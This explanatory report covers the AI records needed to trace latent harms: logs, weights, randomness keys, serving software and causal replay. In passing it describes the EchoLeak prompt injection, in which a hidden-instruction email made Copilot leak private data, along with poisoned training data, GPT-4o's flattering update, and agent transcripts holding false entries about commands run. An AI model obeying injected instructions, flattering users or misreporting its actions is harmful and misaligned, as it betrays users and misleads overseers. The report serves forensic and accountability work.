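# Which AI records must be kept so that harms found years later can be traced

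## Why some AI harms surface late, and what attribution must show

The records of an artificial intelligence (AI) system include logs of its inputs and outputs, the files that hold the model, and notes on the data its developers used. When a system harms someone, investigators use these records to trace the injury to its cause. This is hard even when the harm is immediately obvious, and much harder with latent harm, which exists or develops for years before anyone notices it or links it to its cause. By then the records may be gone, because companies delete old logs, retire models and go bankrupt. European Union law requires the company behind a high-risk AI system to keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs, generally, for at least six months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that neither duty requires the company to keep the model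 itself in running order.

*AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the after-effects of withdrawn AI systems, illustrates how little evidence can remain with the example of a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. There are detailed accounts of the tool's bias but almost none of its effect on the company's hiring practices, so the paper could only infer a lasting influence from how such tools work. This kind of harm can also continue after the software is withdrawn, since staff may keep using categories and thresholds they took from it.

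### The three questions of attribution

Attribution means showing which version of which AI system contributed to a harm, what in that system or its inputs caused the harmful output, and which party was responsible for that cause.

A confident explanation of what caused a harm can be wrong. In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the British health secretary, told Parliament that about 450,000 women in England had missed their final routine breast screening since 2009, and that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. Ministers had received advice that a "computer algorithm failure" was to blame. Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* reported that this advice was incorrect and that thousands of women had received needless warnings. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found confusion over the rules. A service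 specification of November 2013 had arguably promised women screening on terms that no minister had decided on, and nobody had checked that the software could deliver them. Whether the software had erred depended on which rule was in force, so an investigator would have needed the documents setting out the rules as well as the code.

Even the people who built a modern AI system may be unable to tell what caused a harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter its users. Although OpenAI could examine its own model, it offered only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The paper treats an incident as the end of a chain, which can run from design choices such as the training data,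 through outside conditions such as a malicious web page, to a mistake in how the system handles its task. An incident may therefore have several causes, each involving a different party.

The provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a hospital or a bank does. Bad training data is normally the provider's fault and a badly chosen setting the deployer's, so nobody can decide who answers for a harm until they know what caused it. Providers and deployers also tend to write the records that are later used to investigate them. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of AI systems do, addresses this problem.

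### How a harm stays hidden

Providers' automatic monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Somebody noticed those incidents, but when effects are spread thinly over many people, Sidhu and colleagues warn that neither the provider nor the deployer may be able to detect them, and that no single organisation sees all the signs. The field's definitions also tend to focus on sudden events. AIAAIC, a public register of AI incidents, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public".

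Slow bodily injury fits that definition badly. The closest real precedent involves a fixed formula, not AI. From 1999, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with an equation that raised the result for Black patients, at first by 21 percent. A doctor could generally refer a patient for a transplant once the estimate fell below 20. A Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 was therefore given a figure of nearly 22 and had to wait. The transplant network, OPTN, dropped the adjustment in 2022. From 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, hospitals had to find old medical records and backdate the waiting times of patients the adjustment had delayed.

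Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed that search at one transplant centre in Chicago. Of 274 patients eligible for redress, 109 had waiting time restored. Another 104 did not, because the centre could not find the laboratory results it needed. Other clinics probably held some of the results, and in some cases perhaps nobody had run the test early enough. Nationally, more than 21,000 patients gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to *National policy to remedy harms of race-based kidney function estimation* (2026). This repair was possible because the formula was public, so anyone with the patients' data could redo the calculation. If an unpublished AI model had made the estimates, the hospitals would have needed the model as well.

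Bias can also escape notice because each person affected sees only their own decision. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for grant fraud, and the profile disproportionately selected students with a migration background. Students who were investigated did not know which others had been left alone. Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. In the court cases, 97 percent of the students had a migration background, according to *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news outlet.

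Even then, proof was hard to get. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated the checks, had no data on the students' backgrounds, so it used the make-up of their neighbourhoods instead. Only the national statistics office, which had data that PwC lacked, could examine the students themselves, according to a minister's answer to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The earliest victims are the hardest to find. DUO ran pilots between 2009 and 2012, with home visits to about 4,000 students, and about 1,000 of them are thought to have ended up with a lower grant. Cursor reports that this group is poorly documented and that its members must come forward themselves.

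Harm from AI-written software can also be delayed, because a flaw can sit in a program for years until someone exploits it or an unusual input triggers it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 code changes by AI assistants in 6,299 public projects and found 484,366 problems. Almost nine in ten were "code smells", untidiness that makes a program harder to maintain, but 22,687 concerned security. Of the problems that could be tracked, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The figure was 22.8 percent for those more than nine months old, so older problems had survived at about the same rate. AI coding assistants are too new for anyone to have measured a delay of decades, but older software shows that one is possible. While testing its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, and one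 that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Tracing such a flaw to an AI tool usually depends on a signature in the project's history, which people sometimes remove. In a count through March 2026, Georgia Tech researchers confirmed that AI tools had introduced 74 published vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. One project, OpenClaw, relied heavily on AI-written code and had over 300 security advisories. Its developers had removed most traces of AI use, so the researchers could confirm only about 20 as AI-related.

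Poisoned training data, which someone has corrupted on purpose, can lead investigators to look in the wrong place. Goh, Liu and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) that a poisoned medical model can pass the standard tests. When it malfunctions in the clinic, people may mistake the problem for an attack on the running system. A hospital that makes this mistake will search its own recent logs, but the evidence is in data that someone else gathered years earlier.

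### What disappears first, and who can reach the rest

A model's weights are the numbers that, with the software that runs them, determine how it behaves. Training adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and the model that a company starts from is the base model. Many systems add a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for passages to give the model along with each question. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions sent with every request. A log is the running record of requests, answers and other events. Editing the retrieval store or the system prompt can change a system's answers without changing the weights, so a perfect copy of the model may contain no sign of a fault.

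This evidence disappears at very different speeds. Investigators of ordinary computer crime have long followed an "order of volatility", collecting first whatever will vanish first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a nine-layer order for AI systems.

| Layer, most volatile first | What it holds | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
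| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's working state on its specialised chips | Instruments in place beforehand; new requests overwrite it |
| 2. Assembled context window | Everything the model received: system prompt, question, retrieved passages | Someone logging it at the time |
| 3. Network and tool traffic | Messages in transit, including calls to other software | A network capture already running |
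| 4. Host memory | The state of the software that serves the model | Memory forensics, which still copes poorly with AI software |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses, routing decisions | Whether anyone had switched logging on |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents and their search index | A dated snapshot, since the store keeps changing |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Actions by systems that carry out tasks on their own | Whether the surrounding software recorded them |
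| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and copies saved along the way | Access: easy for the holder, closed to others |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Access: usually the original developer's alone |

The rule that goes with the table is to collect the most volatile reachable evidence first, which suits an investigator who arrives within hours or days. After ten years, the contents of the top four rows are gone unless somebody copied them into a log at the time. Whether the contents of the lower rows survive depends on decisions about storage, since a company can delete even model weights, which do not decay by themselves, in an afternoon.

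The second part of the scheme is the investigator's level of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model, as a provider does when examining its own system. Grey-box access covers what surrounds a model in use, such as logs, prompts and the retrieval store, and is what a firm usually has when it deploys another company's model. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, which is often all an outside regulator has at first. Real cases don't always fit one level, since an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

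Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply this to an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspect entry in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour alone, which gives it medium confidence. The regulator can establish that the behaviour was systematic, but not whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs, and it learns that the provider has since updated the model.

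They call the underlying problem a "volatility reachability inversion". The most durable evidence is often also the best at explaining a harm, but the provider usually holds it, out of reach of the party that first suffers the harm. An injured patient is likely to be even worse placed than the regulator in the example, since many patients will never have seen the system's output. Even full access does not guarantee an answer, because methods for tying a large model's behaviour to particular training data are often approximate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat the results of these methods as indications, not proof.

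They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their workflow on a body of real investigations, but litigation supports the point about reach, even for training data, the most stable layer. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a suit in which plaintiffs had to search for their own articles in OpenAI's training data on machines that the company controlled. In November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 person-hours on the search, OpenAI engineers erased their programs and results from one of the machines. The company recovered much of the erased data, but without its folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer rely on it to trace where their articles had appeared.

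### An invented case: the triage system

Suppose that in January 2028 a provider puts on the EU market a language-model system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital deploys it. One version, used in 2029, ranks patients with early kidney disease too low. They wait too long, and some go home without the follow-up they need, but no single visit looks wrong. In 2040, researchers compare outcomes in a patient registry and find the pattern.

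The case is invented, but researchers already test systems of this kind. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several language models on 39,375 patients of a Greek university hospital. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* adds a retrieval store and explains that small errors matter because most emergency visits fall in the middle urgency categories, where a slight change in ranking can greatly change the wait.

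Any of four faults could have produced the low rankings of 2029. The retrieval store may have contained a bad entry about kidney patients. The provider's fine-tuning data may have been skewed against them. The base model, which often comes from another company, may have had the fault before the provider fine-tuned it. Or the hospital may have set too high a threshold score for moving a patient up the queue.

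To tell these apart, investigators in 2040 would want to rerun the 2029 version on the same patients' details, changing one element at a time, such as removing the suspect entry or lowering the threshold. They would need the weights, the 2029 retrieval store, the original inputs and the hospital's settings, and no one organisation is likely to have kept them all. With the registry alone, they could show that certain patients fared worse, but not whether the hospital, the provider or the developer of the base model was responsible. The threshold is easy to lose because it is a single number in a settings file, which the next person to adjust the queue can overwrite. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count configuration among the evidence to collect but do not give it its own layer.

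## Logs of what the system did

The most direct evidence about a low ranking in 2029 would be the execution record, the log of that one run of the triage system. It would contain the system's inputs, the material it retrieved, its calls to other software, its outputs and the settings in force. One line of text is enough to confirm that the system ranked a patient low, but finding out why takes much more information.

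Ezell and colleagues say an activity log for an AI agent should include the model's prompts, any outside content such as web pages, the model's actions and outputs, and its reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, also needs a log. It assembles prompts, passes requests to tools and filters answers, so a fault there can spoil a correct result from the model. If another model checks the answers, the log should include that model's inputs and outputs too. Each entry should have a time and identifiers for the session and for the model or component.

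Logged prompts and outside content can reveal problems in the circumstances of a harm, such as hidden instructions in a web page, while scaffolding logs point to problems in the system's design. Reasoning traces can help identify either kind of problem, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, so investigators should treat it as a lead to check.

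Without these entries, outsiders could only partly explain EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to stop both the instructions coming in and the data going out. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or had identified them and complied anyway. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and a history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out.

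They recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. In 2025 Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected breaches of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An extension on request comes too late for latent harm. They also suggest storing logs for longer from the start wherever incidents are more likely or more serious, which suits the triage system better.

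### Why a transcript is not enough

If the hospital kept only the details the nurse entered in 2029 and the ranking that came back, its record would show that a 58-year-old with swollen ankles and raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function, was ranked "standard". Any of the four possible faults, in the retrieval store, the fine-tuning data, the base model or the threshold, could have produced the same record.

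A fuller log helps investigators narrow down the possible causes. If it includes the retrieved passages, they can check whether the model received the suspect entry at that visit, and rule out the entry for that patient if it didn't. If the log includes the model's score and the hospital's threshold, they might find a score of 0.64 against a threshold of 0.70. A threshold of 0.60 would have moved the patient up, but investigators still wouldn't know whether the score itself was too low.

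Faults from fine-tuning are harder to separate from faults in the base model, because both end up in the same weights. The log only records which version ran. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same patient's details.

Records of what people decided also matter. Sidhu and colleagues say the context companies should preserve includes approvals and changes after launch. In the triage case, those records would show who raised the threshold and why.

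Missing inputs are also a problem in existing collections of logs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs from an older test set that recorded only each agent's outputs. They concluded that in at least 21 percent of these runs, a developer could not reliably work out what had gone wrong.

### Reading a log and testing a cause

Even if the log is complete and includes the suspect entry among the passages that reached the model, investigators still do not know whether the entry mattered, since the model might have ranked the patient low without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

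One of their own measurements shows how easily a count of successful attacks alone can mislead. In a large set of attacks on AI agents, 84.9 percent of the successful ones arrived through responses from outside services, but services also carried the attack in 84.6 percent of the test scenarios they had labelled. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found no clear difference between services and local files. The triage investigators need a similar comparison. If the suspect entry appears in 85 percent of the low rankings of kidney patients, they need to know how often it also appears in the correct rankings.

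Pakhomov and Nijkamp would restore the system to a saved point in the middle of a run, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue. This is a form of replay, which is running the preserved system again on the recorded inputs, either unchanged or with one element altered. They describe four kinds of change, all of which could be applied to the triage case. Investigators could replace the bad entry with a correct one, or with neutral text of the same length to test whether the entry's content, rather than its length, made the difference. They could also present the same words as a nurse's note instead of a reference document, or insert the entry into a visit where it had been absent.

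Correcting the text is not enough for such a test if the error has already had effects outside the text. If the low ranking led staff to give a bed to someone else, correcting the text while leaving the bed occupied creates a situation that would never have arisen without the error. The investigators would have to restart from before the error, or restore the earlier state of the ward along with the text.

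### What Mahale's specification asks for

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, derives the records that tests of this kind need. The specification has four levels. At L0, a provider has the technical documents that EU law requires, plus logs in whatever detail it chose. At L1, an investigator can recover, in order, the steps behind a decision. At L2, the investigator can rerun a step with a different action while keeping the original randomness everywhere else. At L3, the resulting explanation can withstand a hostile reader's scrutiny, and its uncertainty is recorded.

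The levels build on one another through twelve requirements, R1 to R12. R3 and R4 involve a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.

| Purpose | Requirements | What the record must contain | Triage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | R1, R2 (L1) | Identifiers for the run and each step, the step whose output it used, and its type | The ranking used the result of a particular retrieval |
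| Content | R3, R4 (L1) | Each step's inputs and outputs, or a hash with the content retrievable; the rule that produced the decision | Passages, model score and threshold |
| Randomness | R5, R6 (L2) | The key behind each random choice and the probabilities the model drew from | Which wording the model could have produced instead |
| Serving software | R7 (L2) | Model version, numerical precision, software and chips | The 2029 version and the machines that ran it |
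| Outside state | R8, R9 (L2) | Whether a tool is safe to rerun; what it read, and when | Laboratory results as they stood at the visit |
| Retention and shared identifiers | R10, R11 (L3) | Logs kept as long as the technical documents; one identifier across companies, or one party accountable for the whole record | The same visit number in the hospital's and provider's logs |
| Honest reporting | R12 (L3) | The direction of each effect, and how often a ratio had no meaning | A passage with opposing effects on the ranking |

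R4 calls for keeping the rule that turns the system's output into a decision, with a version number and a hash. The hospital would then have a record of the threshold in force at each visit, which is the detail it is most likely to lose. Mahale also bars the use of a model in that rule, because the model's own variation would add noise to every measurement.

The requirements for outside state prevent a rerun from using newer data or repeating real actions. If a tool read the patient's blood results in 2029, a rerun in 2040 must use those results and not the latest ones. If a tool sends referrals, a rerun must not send another, so each tool needs a label stating whether it has real effects, and the record must note every time the rerun blocked a tool. R7 is needed because the same model can produce different text on different chips or under a different server load.

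No provider can satisfy R11 alone when several companies run parts of the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a recruitment system that relies on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how a company building on such a model can lack evidence that it complies with the law when the model's developer does not pass on information. Investigators could use a shared visit number to match entries about the same patient across separate companies' logs, though it would not supply the missing information.

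Mahale considers the step from L1 to L2 the one that matters. An ordered log at L1 shows investigators that the retrieval came before the ranking and supplied text to it. At L2 they can change the retrieval and see what happens to the ranking, and he argues that they can determine which component caused the outcome only once they can do this.

### A worked example

Even a rerun can mislead if the investigator handles randomness badly. A language model usually picks each word by chance from a list of likely ones, so two runs on the same input can differ. When an investigator changes one step, the later steps have to run again, with either new random numbers or the original ones.

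Mahale shows what hangs on this with a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third are inert, meaning that they have no influence on the outcome. The second is a retrieval, *r*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fourth, *e*, executes a tool call on the basis of the retrieval. It copies *r* with probability *q* and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

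*y* = *w*·*r* + (1 − *w*)·*e*

with *q* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5, so the retrieval and the executing step each contribute half. In the original run the steps gave 0, 1, 1 and 1. The random number for the executing step was 0.77, and because that is below 0.9 the step copied the retrieval. The outcome was therefore 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The investigator scores a step by redrawing its choice many times, averaging the resulting outcomes and subtracting the original outcome. With fresh randomness, rerunning the first inert step also redraws the retrieval after it. The retrieval and the executing step then both average 0.5, as does the outcome, so the inert step scores −0.50 even though it did nothing. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same average and the same score. The two scores are equal on every possible run of this chain, so more reruns would not help the investigator tell the two steps apart.

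If the investigator holds the original randomness fixed and changes the first inert step, the retrieval and the executing step both stay at 1. The outcome also stays at 1, so the score is 0. When the investigator redraws the retrieval, half the time it is 1 and the outcome is 1. The other half of the time it is 0, the executing step copies that, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5 and the score is −0.50, as it should be.

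| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Executing step | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column gives each step's direct effect, measured with every later step held at its original action. Half of the retrieval's effect is direct, and the other half passes through the executing step.

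Mahale's abstract includes a counterexample. On about one run in ten, the random number for the executing step is 0.9 or more, and the step does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then 1 and the other is 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whichever value the retrieval takes, and the decisive step scores exactly zero, like the inert ones. This happened in 9.74 percent of 20,000 simulated runs. Fresh randomness also gives zero on these runs, although the retrieval's direct effect still has a size of 0.25.

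The exact cancellation depends on the two halves having equal weight. Mahale tried five other values of *w* and got no exact zeros, but he kept 0.5 because it is the worst case for his method. He concludes that an inert step always scores zero when the randomness is fixed, but a score of zero doesn't prove that a step was inert. An investigator who has the original random number can tell whether a zero came from an inert step or from cancellation, and R5 requires the provider to keep the key that reproduces that number.

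Redrawing also fails for a step that never varies. If *q* were 1, the executing step would always copy the retrieval, so every redraw would return the original action and the step would score zero however much it mattered. If the provider had set the triage model to always choose the most likely word, investigators would have to force a change, for instance by swapping the retrieved passage.

R12 covers steps that have opposing effects. A retrieved passage might lower a patient's score but also cause a later check to flag the patient. When Mahale reverses one sign in the chain and sets *w* to 0.2, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through the executing step, for a total of +0.30. The executing step's "share" of the total is then 133 percent, so the record has to keep the sign of each effect.

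Investigators can also reasonably disagree about which step to name. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), on which Mahale builds, looks for the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule identified the executing step every time, while the retrieval step had the largest effect under fixed randomness in 52. Shah's rule locates the point where the outcome became settled, while Mahale's measure finds the step whose own choice made the difference. If the provider maintained the retrieval store and the hospital ran the tool that acted on it, the choice between these methods could determine which organization is blamed.

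### Randomness that the record leaves out

A saved state without R5 can look correct and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed script, not an AI model, made the decisions. They restored several copies of each state and gave them the same starting number for generating randomness. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

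The snapshots had left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, as would one who checked only the final grades, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such mismatches alter the behaviour of a system with a real model in it.

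Mahale's R5 goes further than saving a position by making each random number depend only on the run, the step and the repetition, so a change early in the run cannot shift the numbers that later steps receive. A provider can do this without extra work when it designs the system, but cannot add it to old logs.

R6, which covers the probabilities behind each word, helps when an altered step changes the text passed to a later step. The model's probabilities then shift, and the same random number may pick another word. With the probabilities from both runs, an investigator can match the runs as closely as is mathematically possible. Mahale calculated how well this works for artificial distributions, not a language model. When 18 percent of the probability had moved to other words, the method picked the same word in 82 percent of draws in every setting. Reusing the random number alone did so in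 between less than 1 percent and 63 percent of draws, with the worst results for large vocabularies.

Nobody has tested the specification on a live deployment, and no provider has tried to meet it. Mahale planned an experiment to see whether the steps that monitoring tools make prominent, such as the slowest or the wordiest, also have the largest causal effects. He published the plan without results because he had no live regulated system to run it on. His arithmetic is sound for the chain he built, but real systems have more steps and noisier outcomes. He claims only that a complete record would make an explanation possible, not that the explanation would be accurate.

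### How often investigators find the right step

In 2026, several groups measured how accurately failures can be diagnosed from logs, mostly by giving an AI model the log of a failed run and comparing its diagnosis with a human expert's. Chen and colleagues did this with 220 failures from three agent systems. With the full log, the best of their methods that only read the log identified the right component in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. When they removed the inputs and the system description, leaving little but outputs, the figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19 percent.

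The ability to rerun the system, which Mahale considers the decisive level, raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent and barely raised component accuracy. The gain may be small partly because of how Chen and colleagues defined the correct answer. Experts chose it by reading the logs, and they blamed a checking component if it missed an error it should have caught. A rerun that established a different physical cause would have counted as a mistake. Even so, the result suggests that a provider with incomplete logs should first record the inputs.

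The original error is harder to find in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which that error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method tested found the exact step in 13.2 percent of cases. The paper's own method, which reorganises the log before the model reads it, found the exact step in 24.1 percent of cases and the responsible role in 51.1 percent.

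*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model was best in every field, and the two open-weight models found the exact error in 17.9 and 19.1 percent of software engineering runs. Locating an error became harder as runs grew longer, but noticing that a run had failed did not. Newer models may well do better.

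These percentages need a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that errors tend to occur at predictable positions in test logs, so a judge can find some of them by guessing from position alone. It therefore reports accuracy as the gain over such a guess. It also cites work arguing that asking for a single step at fault often makes no sense, because several answers are defensible. The expert annotators in Chen and colleagues' study did not always agree either. Before they discussed the doubtful cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

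*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause instead of relying on experts' opinions. It replays the successful opening of a run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run fail, which produced 12,326 examples. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that the paper doesn't report how closely the replays matched the originals.

For a patient seeking redress, identifying the component that failed may matter more than identifying the exact step, because the component usually points to a company. Judges identify the component more accurately than the step, but they were still wrong in about a third of Chen and colleagues' cases and about half of Zhang and colleagues'. A triage visit would probably involve fewer steps than these runs, which should make the failure easier to trace. But everyone in these studies already knew that the run had failed, and had its log.

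### What METR could establish from OpenAI's logs

Real investigations have messier records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in unusual detail the evidence from a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents. Conditions for the investigation were good because the incident was only weeks old, OpenAI cooperated, and three investigators spent six days on its premises with about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning traces, and a copy of a message board holding more than 70,000 messages and files.

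From these they worked out the order of the main events and which models had taken part. To check how complete their evidence was, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they could see only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

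The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them. METR checked its method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the transcripts had included an identifier and a time for every step, as Ezell et al. and Mahale recommend.

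The investigators also had doubts about the records' accuracy. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained some false entries about which commands had run. The false entries METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones, or later edits to the transcripts and the message board. If OpenAI had computed hashes of the entries as they were written and stored the hashes where they could not be altered, METR could have checked for later edits. Hashes would not have exposed an entry that was false when the system logged it.

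Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which was too much to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another case. METR caught those errors but expects it missed others.

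METR had transcripts from the main model involved but could not test its explanations by running the model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

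## Model weights and the software that ran them

With a usable copy of the model, METR could have tested its explanations of what OpenAI's agents did. It could also have run tests that nobody ran at the time, whose results are not in any log. With a copy of the 2029 triage model, investigators in 2040 could give it a thousand invented patients who differ only in their creatinine, and look for the level at which its rankings go wrong.

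### What to keep together

A weights file does nothing by itself. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats anything that may materially affect a hosted system's behaviour, including safety filters, serving code and hardware, as part of its configuration. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists the details that affect the arithmetic. These lists and Mahale's R7 suggest keeping roughly the following package.

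| Item | What it does | What happens in 2040 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at the numerical precision in use | Determine the score of each possible next word | A more precise copy may rank borderline patients differently |
| Adapters | Add-on weight files that some providers produce by fine-tuning | Investigators test the base model without its emergency training |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens and gives each a number | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
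| System prompt and retrieval store | Supply the text that surrounds the patient's details | The model reads something different from what it read in 2029 |
| Safety filters | Block or alter inputs and answers | Investigators may blame the model for a filter's change |
| Routing rules | Decide which model or version handles a request | Investigators may test a version that never handled the patient |
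| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters the choice of words | Nobody can separate chance from cause |
| Software versions, chip type and layout across chips | Carry out the arithmetic | Small numerical differences creep in |
| Batch size | Number of requests that the chips processed together | The same, for reasons explained below |

A version number helps only if someone can still obtain that version. A provider can avoid this problem by storing the installed software with the weights, instead of a list of packages to download again.

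### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one the software picks. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. On most commercial services, the same input can still produce different text at this setting, even though the text should be identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

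Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they perform billions of additions for each token.

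The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that it varied because a chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. He multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results each time, so that could not be the main reason. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest method depends on the size of the batch. The rounding in a user's request therefore varies with how many other people are using the service. Usually this makes no difference to the text, but when two tokens have almost equal scores it can reverse their ranking, and every later token then builds on a different beginning. A kidney patient close to the threshold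 could rank lower when the service is busy than when it is quiet, even with the same details and the same model.

He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 55, or 42 after some improvement.

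Later work has mostly tried to reduce that cost. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted batch invariance the same month. Its deterministic mode can cut the throughput of Llama-3 models on H100 chips by as much as 52 percent, according to *IsoMoE* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) treats full batch invariance as stricter than necessary and gets repeatable results by scheduling and padding requests. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and reached 100 percent agreement between repeated runs in its tests. With ordinary padding, repeated runs of one small model split across two chips agreed only 21.8 percent of the time at a batch size of eight.

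For a hospital, *LLM-42* (2026) may be the most practical of these. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the system generates text at normal speed, then checks it and goes back where the check fails, but only for requests that need repeatable answers. A provider could use it for triage and leave other requests unchanged.

He's kernels guarantee the same result only on the same type of chip with the same software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that spreading a model over a different number of chips can also change its output.

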